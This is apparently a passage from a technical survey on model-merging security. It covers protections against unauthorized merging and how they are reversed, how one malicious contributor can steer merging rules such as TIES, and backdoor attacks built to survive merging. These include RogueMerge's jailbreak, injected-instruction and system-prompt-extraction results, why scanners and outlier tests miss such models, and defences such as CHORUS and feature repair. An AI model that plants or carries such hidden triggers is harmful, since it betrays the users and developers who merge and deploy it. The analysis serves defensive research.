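*Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MergeBarrier. The method applies a rotation to the attention weights, designed to move the merged model as far as possible from the original, and replaces part of each remaining block with a polynomial approximation, so the original weights no longer appear. A merge of an instruction-following model and a mathematics model solved 62.17% of a set of school mathematics problems, but none when the mathematics model was protected. The protected model alone scored 57.88%, down from 58.76% before protection.

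MergeGuard, from *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), also changes the function slightly. It retrains the model with a penalty on large weights, which spreads the skill over many parameters, and then partly undoes the fine-tuning in less important layers. Across eight image tasks, this cut the merged model's accuracy from 84.5% to 40.3%, while the protected models lost an average of 1.8 points on their own tasks. Chen and colleagues tried two ways around the defence, and the better one raised merged accuracy to 64.6%. The base model scores 65.1% without any fine-tuning, so on average the merge still gained nothing from the protected models.

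Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, then showed that most of this protection is reversible. The changes from fine-tuning are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base model's weights, so a protected model is almost entirely a transformed copy of a base model that anyone can download. An attacker can compare the two to estimate the transformation accurately enough to undo it. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the owner used, or whether the owner used one.

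The table gives accuracy on the protected model's task after merging eight image classifiers, averaged over the eight choices of protected model. Without protection, the average accuracy was 67.2%.

| Defence | Protected | After the attempt to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| Anchor-repulsive fine-tuning | 4.6% | 27.4% |

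Li and colleagues argue that recovering the weights hidden by MergeBarrier's polynomials is computationally infeasible. Guo and colleagues avoided having to recover them by substituting the base model's layers, and the attention weights alone retained enough of the skill.

These experiments are more convincing than the accompanying theorem. For attention weights, the theorem guarantees only that the recovered weights differ from the original fine-tuned ones by no more than the length of the task vector. The base model also meets that condition, though it has none of the fine-tuned skill. For reordered hidden units, the theorem guarantees exact recovery if the task vector is short enough.

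The last row of the table shows Guo and colleagues' own defence. During fine-tuning, it pushes the attention weights away from the base weights by at least 5% of the base weights' length, then transforms them. The protected models averaged 88.1% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 88.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) also trains models to resist merging. Its method works for adapters, small add-ons that people publish without the full model, whereas PaRaMS and MergeLock need to change the full set of weights.

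All this work treats the person doing the merging as the thief. A saboteur could exploit the same property, because tests of the submitted model alone would find nothing wrong. But most of these models are easy to recognize because their weights are unusually far from the base model's. Randomly rotating or reordering a layer's weights typically moves them by about 140% of their norm, compared with 0.1–1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' defence moves them by only 5%, but that is still at least five times as far as ordinary fine-tuning does.

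A robust rule can also tolerate one scrambled model if there are enough honest ones. The coordinate-wise median, for example, needs at least two.

### From parameter distance to behaviour

Robust aggregation limits the error δ in the parameters, but users care about what the model does. The standard link between the two is the smoothness bound:

loss(θ + δ) − loss(θ) ≤ ‖gradient at θ‖ · ‖δ‖ + (L/2)‖δ‖²

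At a fully trained model the gradient is close to zero, so only the second term remains. In the example with two hidden units, this bound quickly stops being useful as all four weights of network A shrink in magnitude by the same amount. Near A, the constant L is 2.

| Change in each weight | ‖δ‖ | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
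| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

For the smallest change, the bound is almost exact. At a distance of 1, the bound allows a loss as high as that of a network that always outputs zero, so it no longer rules out complete failure. At a distance of 4, the weights are those of network B, which performs perfectly. Parameter distance can therefore greatly overstate a change in behaviour.

The loss of a real network is harder to bound. ReLU has a kink at zero, so strictly no single curvature limit L holds for every parameter value. Even where one does, it describes only the most sharply curved direction. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and a million others have 0.001, a shift of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the worst direction and by about 0.0005 in a typical one. The bound is 50 in both cases, and the defender has to plan for an increase that large because attackers choose the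 direction.

When the merged models are specialists, the honest mean is usually not a minimum for any of their tasks, so the gradient there isn't zero and the first term of the bound remains. With two attackers among ten contributors, the trimmed mean keeps the second term to at most a third of what honest averaging may already add to the loss. The first term is proportional to the error, so it matters more than the second when the error is small.

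### Low average loss and rare inputs

Even a tight bound on the loss would not rule out serious harm on a few inputs, because the loss is an average over inputs. Suppose an attack raises the loss by 10 on one input in 10,000 and changes nothing else. The average rises by only 0.001, which is easy to miss in an ordinary test. If the affected inputs never occur in the test data, the measured average doesn't rise at all.

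*Attack of the Tails* (2020) showed this in federated learning. Its edge-case backdoors make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but are very unlikely to appear in training or test data. The backdoors worked in image classification, text recognition, word prediction and sentiment analysis.

Attackers can also build up a bias on such inputs over many rounds. Honest contributors' updates normally limit a steady bias during training, but if a change affects only inputs those contributors never see, their loss is flat in that direction and their updates don't counteract it.

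*Attack of the Tails* also proves that, in general, a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. Making models robust to adversarial examples was already a major unsolved problem. The paper adds that an efficient method for detecting every backdoor in a federated model is unlikely to exist. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that catch the backdoors attackers actually use. But such methods need information about how the model behaves on particular inputs, which a bound on parameter distance doesn't provide.

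## What one malicious model does to a merged model

People who merge language models usually use task arithmetic, TIES, DARE or DELLA instead of the median or Krum. Researchers designed these methods to keep honest contributors' skills from interfering with one another. None of the four limits what a single contributor can do, although some of their steps resemble robust statistics. TIES holds a vote on each parameter and discards the losing side, while DARE and DELLA discard part of every submission.

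### Four merging methods as aggregation rules

Task arithmetic is a weighted sum of task vectors, so one contributor can force any result, as with the plain mean. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a common setting in which the merging coefficient is 0.3 regardless of the number of models. In a merge of ten models, this gives a malicious vector three times the weight it would have in an average, and adding honest models doesn't reduce that weight.

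TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, typically the top 20% by absolute size, and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each parameter. The positive entries and the negative entries are added up separately, and the side with the larger total wins.
3. Average the entries on the winning side, ignoring the losing side and the zeros.

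Suppose four honest contributors send +0.1 for some parameter, an attacker sends −1.0, and all five entries survive trimming. The negative total is larger in magnitude (1.0 against 0.4), so TIES discards all four honest values and returns the attacker's −1.0 undivided. TIES is worse here than the plain mean, which would be −0.12. The attacker can move the result without limit by sending a larger negative value, so the breakdown point of TIES is 1/n, the same as the mean's.

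*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) mentions another way to hold the election, a majority vote in which each contributor gets one vote. The table compares the two versions under different attacks on the same four honest values.

| Attacker sends | Mean | TIES | TIES with majority vote | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.12 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
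| −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +1.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.1 |

TIES resists weak opposition. An attacker who sends −0.39 has no effect, but one who sends −0.41 changes the merged value to exactly −0.41. The majority vote prevents this but still lets an attacker exaggerate in the direction the honest contributors favour. If the attacker sends +1000, the result is about 200, so the breakdown point is still 1/n. The honest values in this example are all 0.1, so a rule with a finite robustness coefficient would have to return exactly 0.1 whatever the attacker sends.

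With only two models, a majority vote can't settle a conflict. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a two-model version of TIES that keeps the larger entry.

Trimming can also help the attacker. Each submission loses the same share of its entries regardless of its norm, so trimming doesn't penalize an unusually large vector. If four honest models each kept a random 20% of their entries, all four would have a zero at 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the parameters. A malicious entry that survives trimming at one of these parameters is the only nonzero entry there, so TIES passes it on at full size, even if it is small.

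Control over the signs of a task vector's largest entries matters a great deal. Performance collapsed when Yadav and colleagues reversed the signs of the largest 20–30% of entries, but reversing the rest had little effect.

TIES has these weaknesses because it keeps skills that only one model has, which is also what makes it useful. In the earlier example of five specialists, where the median deleted every skill, TIES would keep all five at full strength, including the attacker's.

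*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes DARE as dropping each entry of a task vector with probability p and dividing the remaining entries by 1 − p. DARE doesn't compare contributors. If p is 0.9, an entry of −1.0 becomes −10 one time in ten and zero otherwise, so its average is still −1.0. Over millions of parameters, these random changes largely cancel along any fixed direction. DARE followed by task arithmetic is therefore a noisy version of task arithmetic, with the same breakdown point.

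DELLA also drops entries at random, but it is more likely to keep large ones, which a robust rule would treat as more suspect.

### When merging dilutes a backdoor

Merging can still weaken an attack that wasn't designed to survive it. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence against backdoors in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned five copies of the language model BERT to classify film reviews, planted a different kind of backdoor in each, and averaged the parameters with those of other models. The table gives the attack success rates.

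| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five merged with one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one class | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

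The last column is above zero because the altered text sometimes causes a clean model to give the attacker's answer by accident. In the six-model merge, the average success rate was 23.1%, compared with 18.4% for the clean model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Merging the five backdoored models without a clean one worked nearly as well, because each backdoor had a different trigger, so four of the five models did not respond to any given trigger.

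The sign election in TIES added no meaningful protection. The average success rate was 22.8% with TIES and 23.1% with the plain mean. When the clean models came from other review data sets, TIES did worse than the mean.

The protection also depends on how strong the backdoor is and which clean models are merged with the backdoored one. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes over its data was merged with a clean model trained for three, the backdoor still succeeded 67.3% of the time. The rare-word backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time after merging with one clean model trained on a different set of film reviews. Adding two more clean models, trained on restaurant and product reviews, reduced its success rate to 13.1%.

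Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) help explain this pattern in *Backdoor Vectors*. They subtracted a clean model's parameters from those of a backdoored model trained on the same task, which isolates the change due to the backdoor. As they added more of this difference to a clean image classifier, the attack success rate rose sharply while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Averaging n models cuts the difference to 1/n of its original size, which can be too little for the trigger to work. But an attacker who expects this can strengthen the backdoor in advance, and Pawlak and colleagues made even a simple one survive merging.

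Dilution also doesn't protect against every kind of attack. Gangwal and Sharma (2025) found in *Merge Now, Regret Later* that merged image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made with a related model.

### Backdoors that survive merging

BadMerging was the first backdoor attack designed for model merging. Zhang and colleagues merged six image classifiers for different tasks, one of them malicious, using five merging methods. Ordinary backdoors, most of which had worked every time before merging, succeeded less than 30% of the time afterwards. BadMerging succeeded 97–100% of the time, with a trigger covering 1% of the image. Under task arithmetic, the merged model's average accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge without the attacker.

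Pawlak and colleagues trace this resilience to weaknesses in the base model. Anyone can download the base model and look for patterns that already tend to fool it. Merging scales down the malicious task vector but not the base model's weights, so a trigger that exploits the base model loses much less of its effect than an ordinary one.

The attacker can also target skills that other contributors supplied. In one test, the malicious model was a classifier for everyday objects, and an honest contributor supplied the ability to read traffic signs. The malicious model still made the merged model mistake other signs for stop signs, and this worked 99% of the time under task arithmetic. Attacks of this kind against one car model succeeded 89–100% of the time across merging methods.

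Adding models from honest contributors weakened the BadMerging attack only slightly. Its success rate on the attacker's own task fell from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight.

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to large language models. Its backdoor succeeded 92–100% of the time in merges of three text classifiers based on Llama-3-8B, under task arithmetic, DARE, DELLA and a related method, Model Breadcrumbs. An ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero after merging. An older attack, LoBAM, worked every time if its harmful change was large enough, but the malicious model then scored zero on its own task, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it.

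### RogueMerge and generated text

Text generation is harder to attack than classification. A classifier picks one answer from a short list, but a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and a small shift in its parameters can alter each later choice. RogueMerge, from the same lead researcher as BadMerging, addresses this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested it on over 170 merged language models across six merging methods.

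By default, the merge combined four versions of LLaMA-3-8B, each fine-tuned for a different task: following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. The attacker supplied the instruction-following model without knowing the merging method or the other models. For the jailbreak tests, the merge also included a model trained specifically for safety, which made the attack harder.

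The table gives success rates under task arithmetic. "Familiar" prompts resemble those the attacker trained on, and "new" prompts come from other sources or tasks.

| Attack | Clean merge, familiar / new | RogueMerge, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 100% / 99% |
| Jailbreaking | 3% / 18% | 76% / 68% |
| Following instructions injected into a prompt | 33% / 34% | 53% / 47% |
| Revealing a hidden system prompt | 9% / 6% | 78% / 78% |

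The increase is smallest for injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues score this attack by whether the model completes the injected task correctly, so the attack can count as a failure when a weak model follows the instruction but gets the task wrong. With the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B as the base, the rates rose to 57% and 56.5%.

Earlier attacks did much worse on backdoors. Merge Hijacking and ordinary malicious fine-tuning both fell to zero under all four merging methods in the main comparison. Yuan and colleagues had success rates of over 90%, and the contrast fits the idea that generated text is harder to attack than classification. LoBAM kept between 6% and 74% of its effect, depending on the merging method and the prompts.

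LoBAM's results are especially useful for comparing merging methods because the attack succeeded only partly. Its backdoor worked on 13% of familiar prompts and 39% of new ones under task arithmetic, on 26% and 70% under TIES, and on 45% and 74% under DELLA. The methods scaled the task vectors differently, so sign elections and dropping entries may not fully explain the higher rates under TIES and DELLA. But neither method offered protection against this attack. AIM, which adjusts each parameter according to the model's internal activity, reduced the rates to 6% and 25%.

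RogueMerge's backdoor worked on at least 96% of prompts under every method. Its jailbreak results varied more:

| Merging method | Clean merge, familiar / new | RogueMerge, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 3% / 18% | 76% / 68% |
| TIES | 2% / 36% | 92% / 72% |
| DARE | 2% / 27% | 89% / 66% |
| DELLA | 1% / 20% | 54% / 61% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 1% / 32% | 80% / 72% |
| AIM | 2% / 33% | 87% / 72% |

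DELLA weakened the jailbreak attack the most, but most jailbreak attempts still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues think DELLA's row-by-row sampling happens to remove parts that the attack depends on.

The attack also worked when the attacker made wrong assumptions about the merge. When the honest models came from a version of LLaMA-3 with further training on astronomy, the backdoor still worked 84% of the time and jailbreaks worked 72% of the time. Merging more models, up to five task models, reduced jailbreak success from 88% to 64%.

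Testing the merged model for usefulness would not have exposed the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness as average performance on the merged tasks relative to the base model. Under task arithmetic, clean merges scored 123% and merges that included a malicious model scored 128–133%, because the attacker had trained the malicious model to stay useful after merging. Someone who chooses models by testing them on held-out data, as Ilharco and colleagues did with checkpoints from Hugging Face, might therefore prefer the malicious model.

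### Limiting the length of task vectors

Norm clipping shortens any task vector that exceeds a chosen length. Of the tested defences, it is the closest to a robust aggregation rule, because it limits how far one contributor can move the merged parameters. The table shows attack success over all prompts at three length limits, with usefulness in brackets.

| Length limit | Backdoor | Injected instructions | Jailbreaking | Revealing system prompt |
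|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% (132%) | 49.0% (133%) | 69.8% (128%) | 78.0% (129%) |
| 1.5 | 80.0% (130%) | 45.3% (128%) | 46.5% (117%) | 67.7% (126%) |
| 1.0 | 40.5% (123%) | 44.0% (128%) | 40.3% (115%) | 68.3% (126%) |
| 0.5 | 0% (112%) | 36.7% (121%) | 29.5% (114%) | 66.0% (112%) |
| None, clean merge | 0% (123%) | 33.7% (123%) | 14.5% (123%) | 7.0% (123%) |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of usefulness prohibitive. Against the backdoor, however, the middle limit left usefulness at 123%, the same as in a clean merge, although the backdoor still worked 40.5% of the time. Completely removing the backdoor lowered usefulness to 112%, erasing about half of merging's gain over the base model.

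They also say that clipping had little effect on injected instructions. But the strictest limit removed about four-fifths of the increase the attack caused over the clean merge, and it reduced usefulness only slightly. Clipping did fail against the attack that reveals system prompts, which still succeeded 66% of the time.

As with clipping during training, a limit loose enough to let an honest skill through gives the attacker just as much room.

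### Retraining and pruning the suspect model

A defender can also try to repair the malicious model before merging it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean instruction data, which reduced the jailbreak success rate from 69.8% to 58.3% but lowered the success rates of the other three attacks by at most one percentage point. More passes over the data didn't help.

Knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, worked better against the backdoor. Using a smaller clean model as the teacher reduced the backdoor's success rate to 59.8%, but reduced the other attacks' success rates by only about four points each.

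Pruning deletes parameters that seem important to an attack, which the defender found here using examples of that attack. This reduced the attacks' success rates to 45% for injected instructions, 63% for jailbreaking and 37.3% for revealing system prompts. Zhang and colleagues call these reductions slight, although the last is more than half. Pruning barely reduced usefulness, but a defender needs to know which attack to look for.

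### Why outlier tests miss the malicious model

Zhang and colleagues also screened the task vectors statistically. They calculated each vector's average cosine distance to the others, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. In the jailbreak test, the malicious vector's average was 0.9634, within the honest range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. They then tried to separate the malicious and honest vectors by clustering. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.02.

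The honest vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they form no cluster that would make the malicious vector an outlier. The malicious vector was even slightly closer to the others than most honest vectors were. If all the vectors had the same length, Krum, which favors submissions close to the rest, would probably rank it among the best candidates. A coordinate-wise median would also have no basis for singling it out, because a harmful skill spread over many parameters looks much like an honest one.

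Outlier tests have a clearer baseline when all the models perform the same task. Pawlak and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.55 between task vectors for the same image task. But a backdoored model that performs the task well probably shares much of that similarity. When Zhang and colleagues averaged several models for one task, BadMerging's success rate stayed above 90% even as they added honest models.

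Methods that look for the attack itself can also miss it. BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's target output, gave RogueMerge's target a score of 0.38, below its alarm threshold of 0.85. Another scanner's top 20 candidates did not include the trigger. Testing with jailbreak prompts exposes a jailbreak weakness that is always active, but an attacker can make the weakness depend on a secret trigger. In tests of this version, the jailbreak success rate without the trigger stayed within 3.5 percentage points of a clean model's, while the rate with the trigger was almost as high as for the always-active version.

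Checking each submission separately can also miss harm that appears only after merging. Li and colleagues altered pairs of models so that the merged model gave harmful answers to 72–85% of harmful requests, although some of the altered models already answered about a quarter of such requests before merging.

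## Checks and repairs that use more than the submitted weights

A defender can't always tell an honest specialist from an attacker by the submitted weights alone. The defender then needs extra information, such as trusted data for testing each submission or knowledge of what an attack is likely to look like. Another option is to keep the models separate and combine only their answers.

### Scoring updates on trusted data

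FLTrust (Cao et al., 2020) has the server compute its own update from a small clean dataset. The server scores each contributor by the cosine similarity between the contributor's update and its own, and ignores anyone with a negative score. It then rescales the remaining updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by score. Honest contributors no longer need to be in the majority, because the reference comes from the server. But the clean data has to cover everything the contributors are meant to learn. If it covers only arithmetic, a model fine-tuned for translation could have an update perpendicular to the server's and get a weight of zero.

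A more direct test is whether an update lowers the loss. This is the core of Gauntlet, a screening system for open training runs described by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator calculates

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where Δ is the submitted update, L is the loss on a small random batch of training data, and β is a step size smaller than the learning rate. Take the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 1, with β = 0.05. An honest contributor sends the gradient, −4, which lowers the loss from 4 to 3.24 and scores 0.76. An attacker who sends +4 raises the loss to 4.84 and scores −0.84.

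The scores vary widely between rounds, so Gauntlet converts them into a running ranking with a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It also gives each contributor its own share of the data and checks whether the contributor's update improves the model more on that share than on random data. Someone who copies another contributor's update tends to fail this check. Tests that need less computation catch late or malformed submissions and contributors whose copy of the model has fallen more than three steps behind.

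### What open training runs have measured

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who joined. The model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2% on three standard tests, about as good as the 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% scored by a conventionally trained model of the same size. This shows that open participation need not lower quality, but nobody knows how many participants, if any, were malicious.

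The controlled tests covered only two kinds of unusual contributor. One trained on twice as much data and rose in the ranking, and the other paused for three rounds and fell. The tests included no attackers, let alone any who knew the scoring rule.

Gauntlet's developers acknowledge that one harmful update can get through before its contributor's rank falls. The validator could score only five contributors per round, while the system averaged updates from the fifteen highest-ranked. At least ten updates therefore entered the model without a loss test in that round. An attacker could earn a high rank honestly and then start sending harmful updates. Gauntlet limits the damage by rescaling all updates to the same length, so that no single one can dominate.

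Backdoors are a more basic problem for this kind of score. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs barely changes the average loss, so normal variation in scores would almost certainly hide it. An attacker can also add a backdoor to an otherwise useful update and still get a good score. Gauntlet pays contributors according to their scores, which discourages laziness and copying, but a saboteur may not care about the payment.

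The much larger Covenant-72B run used the same system. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had an average of 24.4 active contributors and included updates from 16.9 of them. Gauntlet left out almost a third of the submissions, including some that looked like copies. The report does not break down how many were faulty, lazy or hostile, and its benchmarks measure only the finished model's ability.

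Avraham and colleagues describe Agora, in which a gatekeeper verifies each newcomer's software package before admitting it, instead of screening its updates. Contributors hold only middle slices of the network, and the operators run the first and last slices. The averaging within each slice is a plain weighted mean, so that step has no robust rule to limit a node that got past the gatekeeper. The developers studied failures, slow connections and nodes joining and leaving, but not attacks.

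Keeping contributors away from the model's first and last layers makes a backdoor harder to plant but may not prevent one. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies an attacker who holds a single middle slice of the model during fine-tuning and wants the model to answer unsafe prompts.

An auditor could also check the training process, for example by asking contributors for their training records and looking for sudden jumps in the loss. But *PoTS* (2025), which proposes auditing individual training steps, notes that an earlier check based on weight updates and loss patterns failed to detect backdoors.

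All these checks on updates require someone to examine individual contributions, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) resolves this conflict for the coordinate-wise median. Participants secretly answer whether their value for a parameter is below some threshold, and the protocol reveals only a slightly noisy count. Each count halves the range in which the median can lie, so finding it to within 0.001 in a range of width 2 takes 11 counts. The protocol works when fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious, and it was tested with up to a million participants. A loss test on hidden updates would be much harder, because someone would have to run the whole network under encryption.

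### Probing how a submitted model behaves

A combiner who can run a submitted model can also test its responses to prompts. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called CHORUS that does this. In the main experiments, 16 organizations fine-tuned a language model together without a server by exchanging small adapters with their neighbours. One malicious organization trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing a secret trigger. With no defence, the backdoor spread to organizations that never trained on a poisoned example. It worked 48–63% of the time on the attacker's neighbours, depending on the model and data, and up to 78% of the time on the worst-affected organization.

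CHORUS puts each adapter through two tests:

- The receiver shows the adapter a few example conversations, including one in which a request containing an arbitrary word meets with a refusal, and then makes another request with that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even if the word isn't the real trigger. All the receivers of an adapter share their results and vote.
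- The receiver collects refusals that the adapter produces without such an example. It then measures how much more likely each refusal becomes when the prompt includes it. If the adapter has memorized the sentence, showing it makes less difference than it does to the receiver's own adapter.

In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. The attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell to at most 2.2%, and CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. Biswas and colleagues also tested AlignIns, which flags adapters whose signs or direction differ from the rest. It rejected over a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. A test based only on weights should do badly in this setting, because the organizations had different kinds of data and so even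 their honest adapters differed from one another.

The threat model assumes that attackers know how CHORUS works, but the main results come from attackers who poison their training and ignore what others send. Their adapters are easier to catch than one trained to pass both tests. CHORUS also needs an honest majority among each organization's neighbours. Both tests check for refusals, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would probably pass them.

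### Subtracting a backdoor's direction

A defender may not know which trigger an attacker chose but still know roughly how backdoors change a model's parameters. Pawlak and colleagues use this to repair a merged model without identifying which contributed model is malicious. The defender fine-tunes two copies of the base model on any convenient dataset, keeping one clean and planting a simple backdoor in the other, such as one triggered by a white square. The difference between the backdoored and clean copies' parameters is the backdoor's direction in parameter space, and the defender subtracts a multiple of it from the merged model.

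This can work only if different backdoors change the parameters in similar ways. For three image tasks, the cosine similarity between a simple backdoor's direction and that of BadMerging, the attack designed to survive merging, was between 0.50 and 0.67. Subtracting the best multiple of a vector with cosine similarity c leaves √(1 − c²) of the original length, which is 75–86% here. Most of the malicious change therefore remains, although weakening a backdoor slightly can sometimes stop it from working.

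The table shows results for merges of ten image classifiers for the same task, one of which is malicious. The first two rows are for BadMerging, and the last two are for a stronger version that Pawlak and colleagues made by combining several backdoors.

| Attack and task | Attack success before | After subtraction | Accuracy before | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 16.6% | 89.7% | 89.6% |
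| BadMerging, ImageNet-100 | 84.0% | 65.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Stronger attack, CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Stronger attack, ImageNet-100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

Subtracting a larger multiple reduced BadMerging's success rate to 11.1% and 50.7% on the two tasks and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. It also cut the stronger attack's success rate to 64.9% on CIFAR-100, but the rate on ImageNet-100 was still 99.1%. The stronger attack's designers built it to survive merging, not subtraction, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better still. Pawlak and colleagues call subtraction a simple baseline for later work, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

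Some of BadMerging's triggers still worked on merges in which every model was clean, because the triggers exploit weaknesses in the base model. An attacker can therefore use such a trigger on the finished merge without contributing anything, and no screening of contributors can prevent this.

Subtraction did much more harm in a merge of different tasks. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, merged six image classifiers, each trained for a different task, and subtraction lowered their average accuracy by 21 points. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of separating the parameters that matter for the backdoor from those that matter for the intended tasks. In the ten-model merges, nine clean models had learned the same task, so they probably made up for much of what subtraction removed.

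### Repairing features instead of parameters

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, Linear Feature Path Minimization, which works on a network's features, the numbers it computes in its inner layers before giving an answer. The defender needs the base model and a set of clean labelled images, but no knowledge of the trigger or of which model is malicious. The repair has three steps:

1. Divide the merged model's features into a part that helps it classify the clean images correctly and a part that doesn't. Then find a pattern that, when added to images, strongly changes the second part but leaves the first part alone. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger.
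2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model to classify images correctly with and without the pattern, including when its features are mixed with those of the merged model.
3. Mix the parameters of this repair model into the merged model.

The second step trains on mixed features, but the third mixes parameters. This works if mixing the parameters of two models has nearly the same effect as mixing their features, which often holds for models fine-tuned from the same base. For a mix with shares α and 1 − α, Zhu and colleagues bound the difference by

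α(1 − α)/2 · λ‖δ‖²

where δ is the difference between the two parameter vectors and λ is the largest curvature of the features between them. An equal mix gives λ‖δ‖²/8, the same form as the earlier bound on how much averaging can raise the loss. Like that bound, it helps only when the two models are close together.

In the experiments, the defender used 10,000 ordinary photographs. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks and the attack success rate on the targeted task. It includes PAM, an existing repair method that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. The last two columns show results when the attacker knows how the new repair works and makes the backdoor's features resemble those of clean images.

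| Repair | Accuracy, BadMerging | Attack success | Accuracy, informed attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 98.4% | 62.7% | 99.96% |
| Subtraction | 42.9% | 64.2% | 44.0% | 80.1% |
| PAM | 46.7% | 4.4% | 49.1% | 18.1% |
| Feature repair | 58.7% | 0.5% | 57.1% | 2.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than there is for subtraction, though the same researchers designed both the repair and the informed attack. The loss of accuracy averaged five points but varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 didn't change, but it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs. The repair photographs may have had too little in common with those tasks. If so, this defence has the same weakness as FLTrust, which is that a specialist's skill can be lost if the trusted data doesn't cover it.

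Feature repair's advantage over PAM was also much smaller against LoBAM. Feature repair cut the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 3.8%, with 54.5% accuracy, while PAM cut it to 3.1%, with 52.2% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear whether the method would remove a backdoor from a model that generates text. The bound does not resolve this, because it concerns the mixing of features and does not show that the stand-in pattern resembles the attacker's trigger.

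### Combining answers instead of parameters

The third option is to leave the models unmerged, have each one answer the question, and combine the answers on a server. This works even when averaging the weights of two good networks would give a useless one. The two small networks whose hidden units were in opposite orders both return x, so the average of their answers is also x. Models altered to spoil a merge also do no harm, as long as they still give good answers.

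*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach for classification. Each model reports a probability for every class, and the server picks the class with the highest combined probability. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, even a plain mean limits attackers' influence. Four attackers among 17 models can change a class's average probability by at most 4/17, or about 0.24. They can reduce the leading class's margin over the runner-up by at most twice that, about 0.47, so they can't overturn a wider lead.

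A robust rule can do better if the models agree. For the trimmed mean, Dhasade and colleagues prove that attackers can't change the answer if the margin is at least

2 · (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' honest probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. The first square root accounts for the trimmed mean's error in estimating the average of the models that stay honest. The second accounts for the gap between that average and the average all n models would have given without an attack. The factor of 2 is needed because the leading class may lose probability while the runner-up gains it.

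With four attackers among 17 models, the published κ of 3.85 requires a margin of 5.6σ. Using the trimmed mean's exact coefficient, 4/9, reduces this to 2.6σ. If σ is 0.1, a margin of 0.26 is enough, compared with 0.47 for the plain mean. But once σ exceeds about 0.18, the plain mean has the better guarantee. Trimming answers, like trimming parameters, helps little when honest models disagree.

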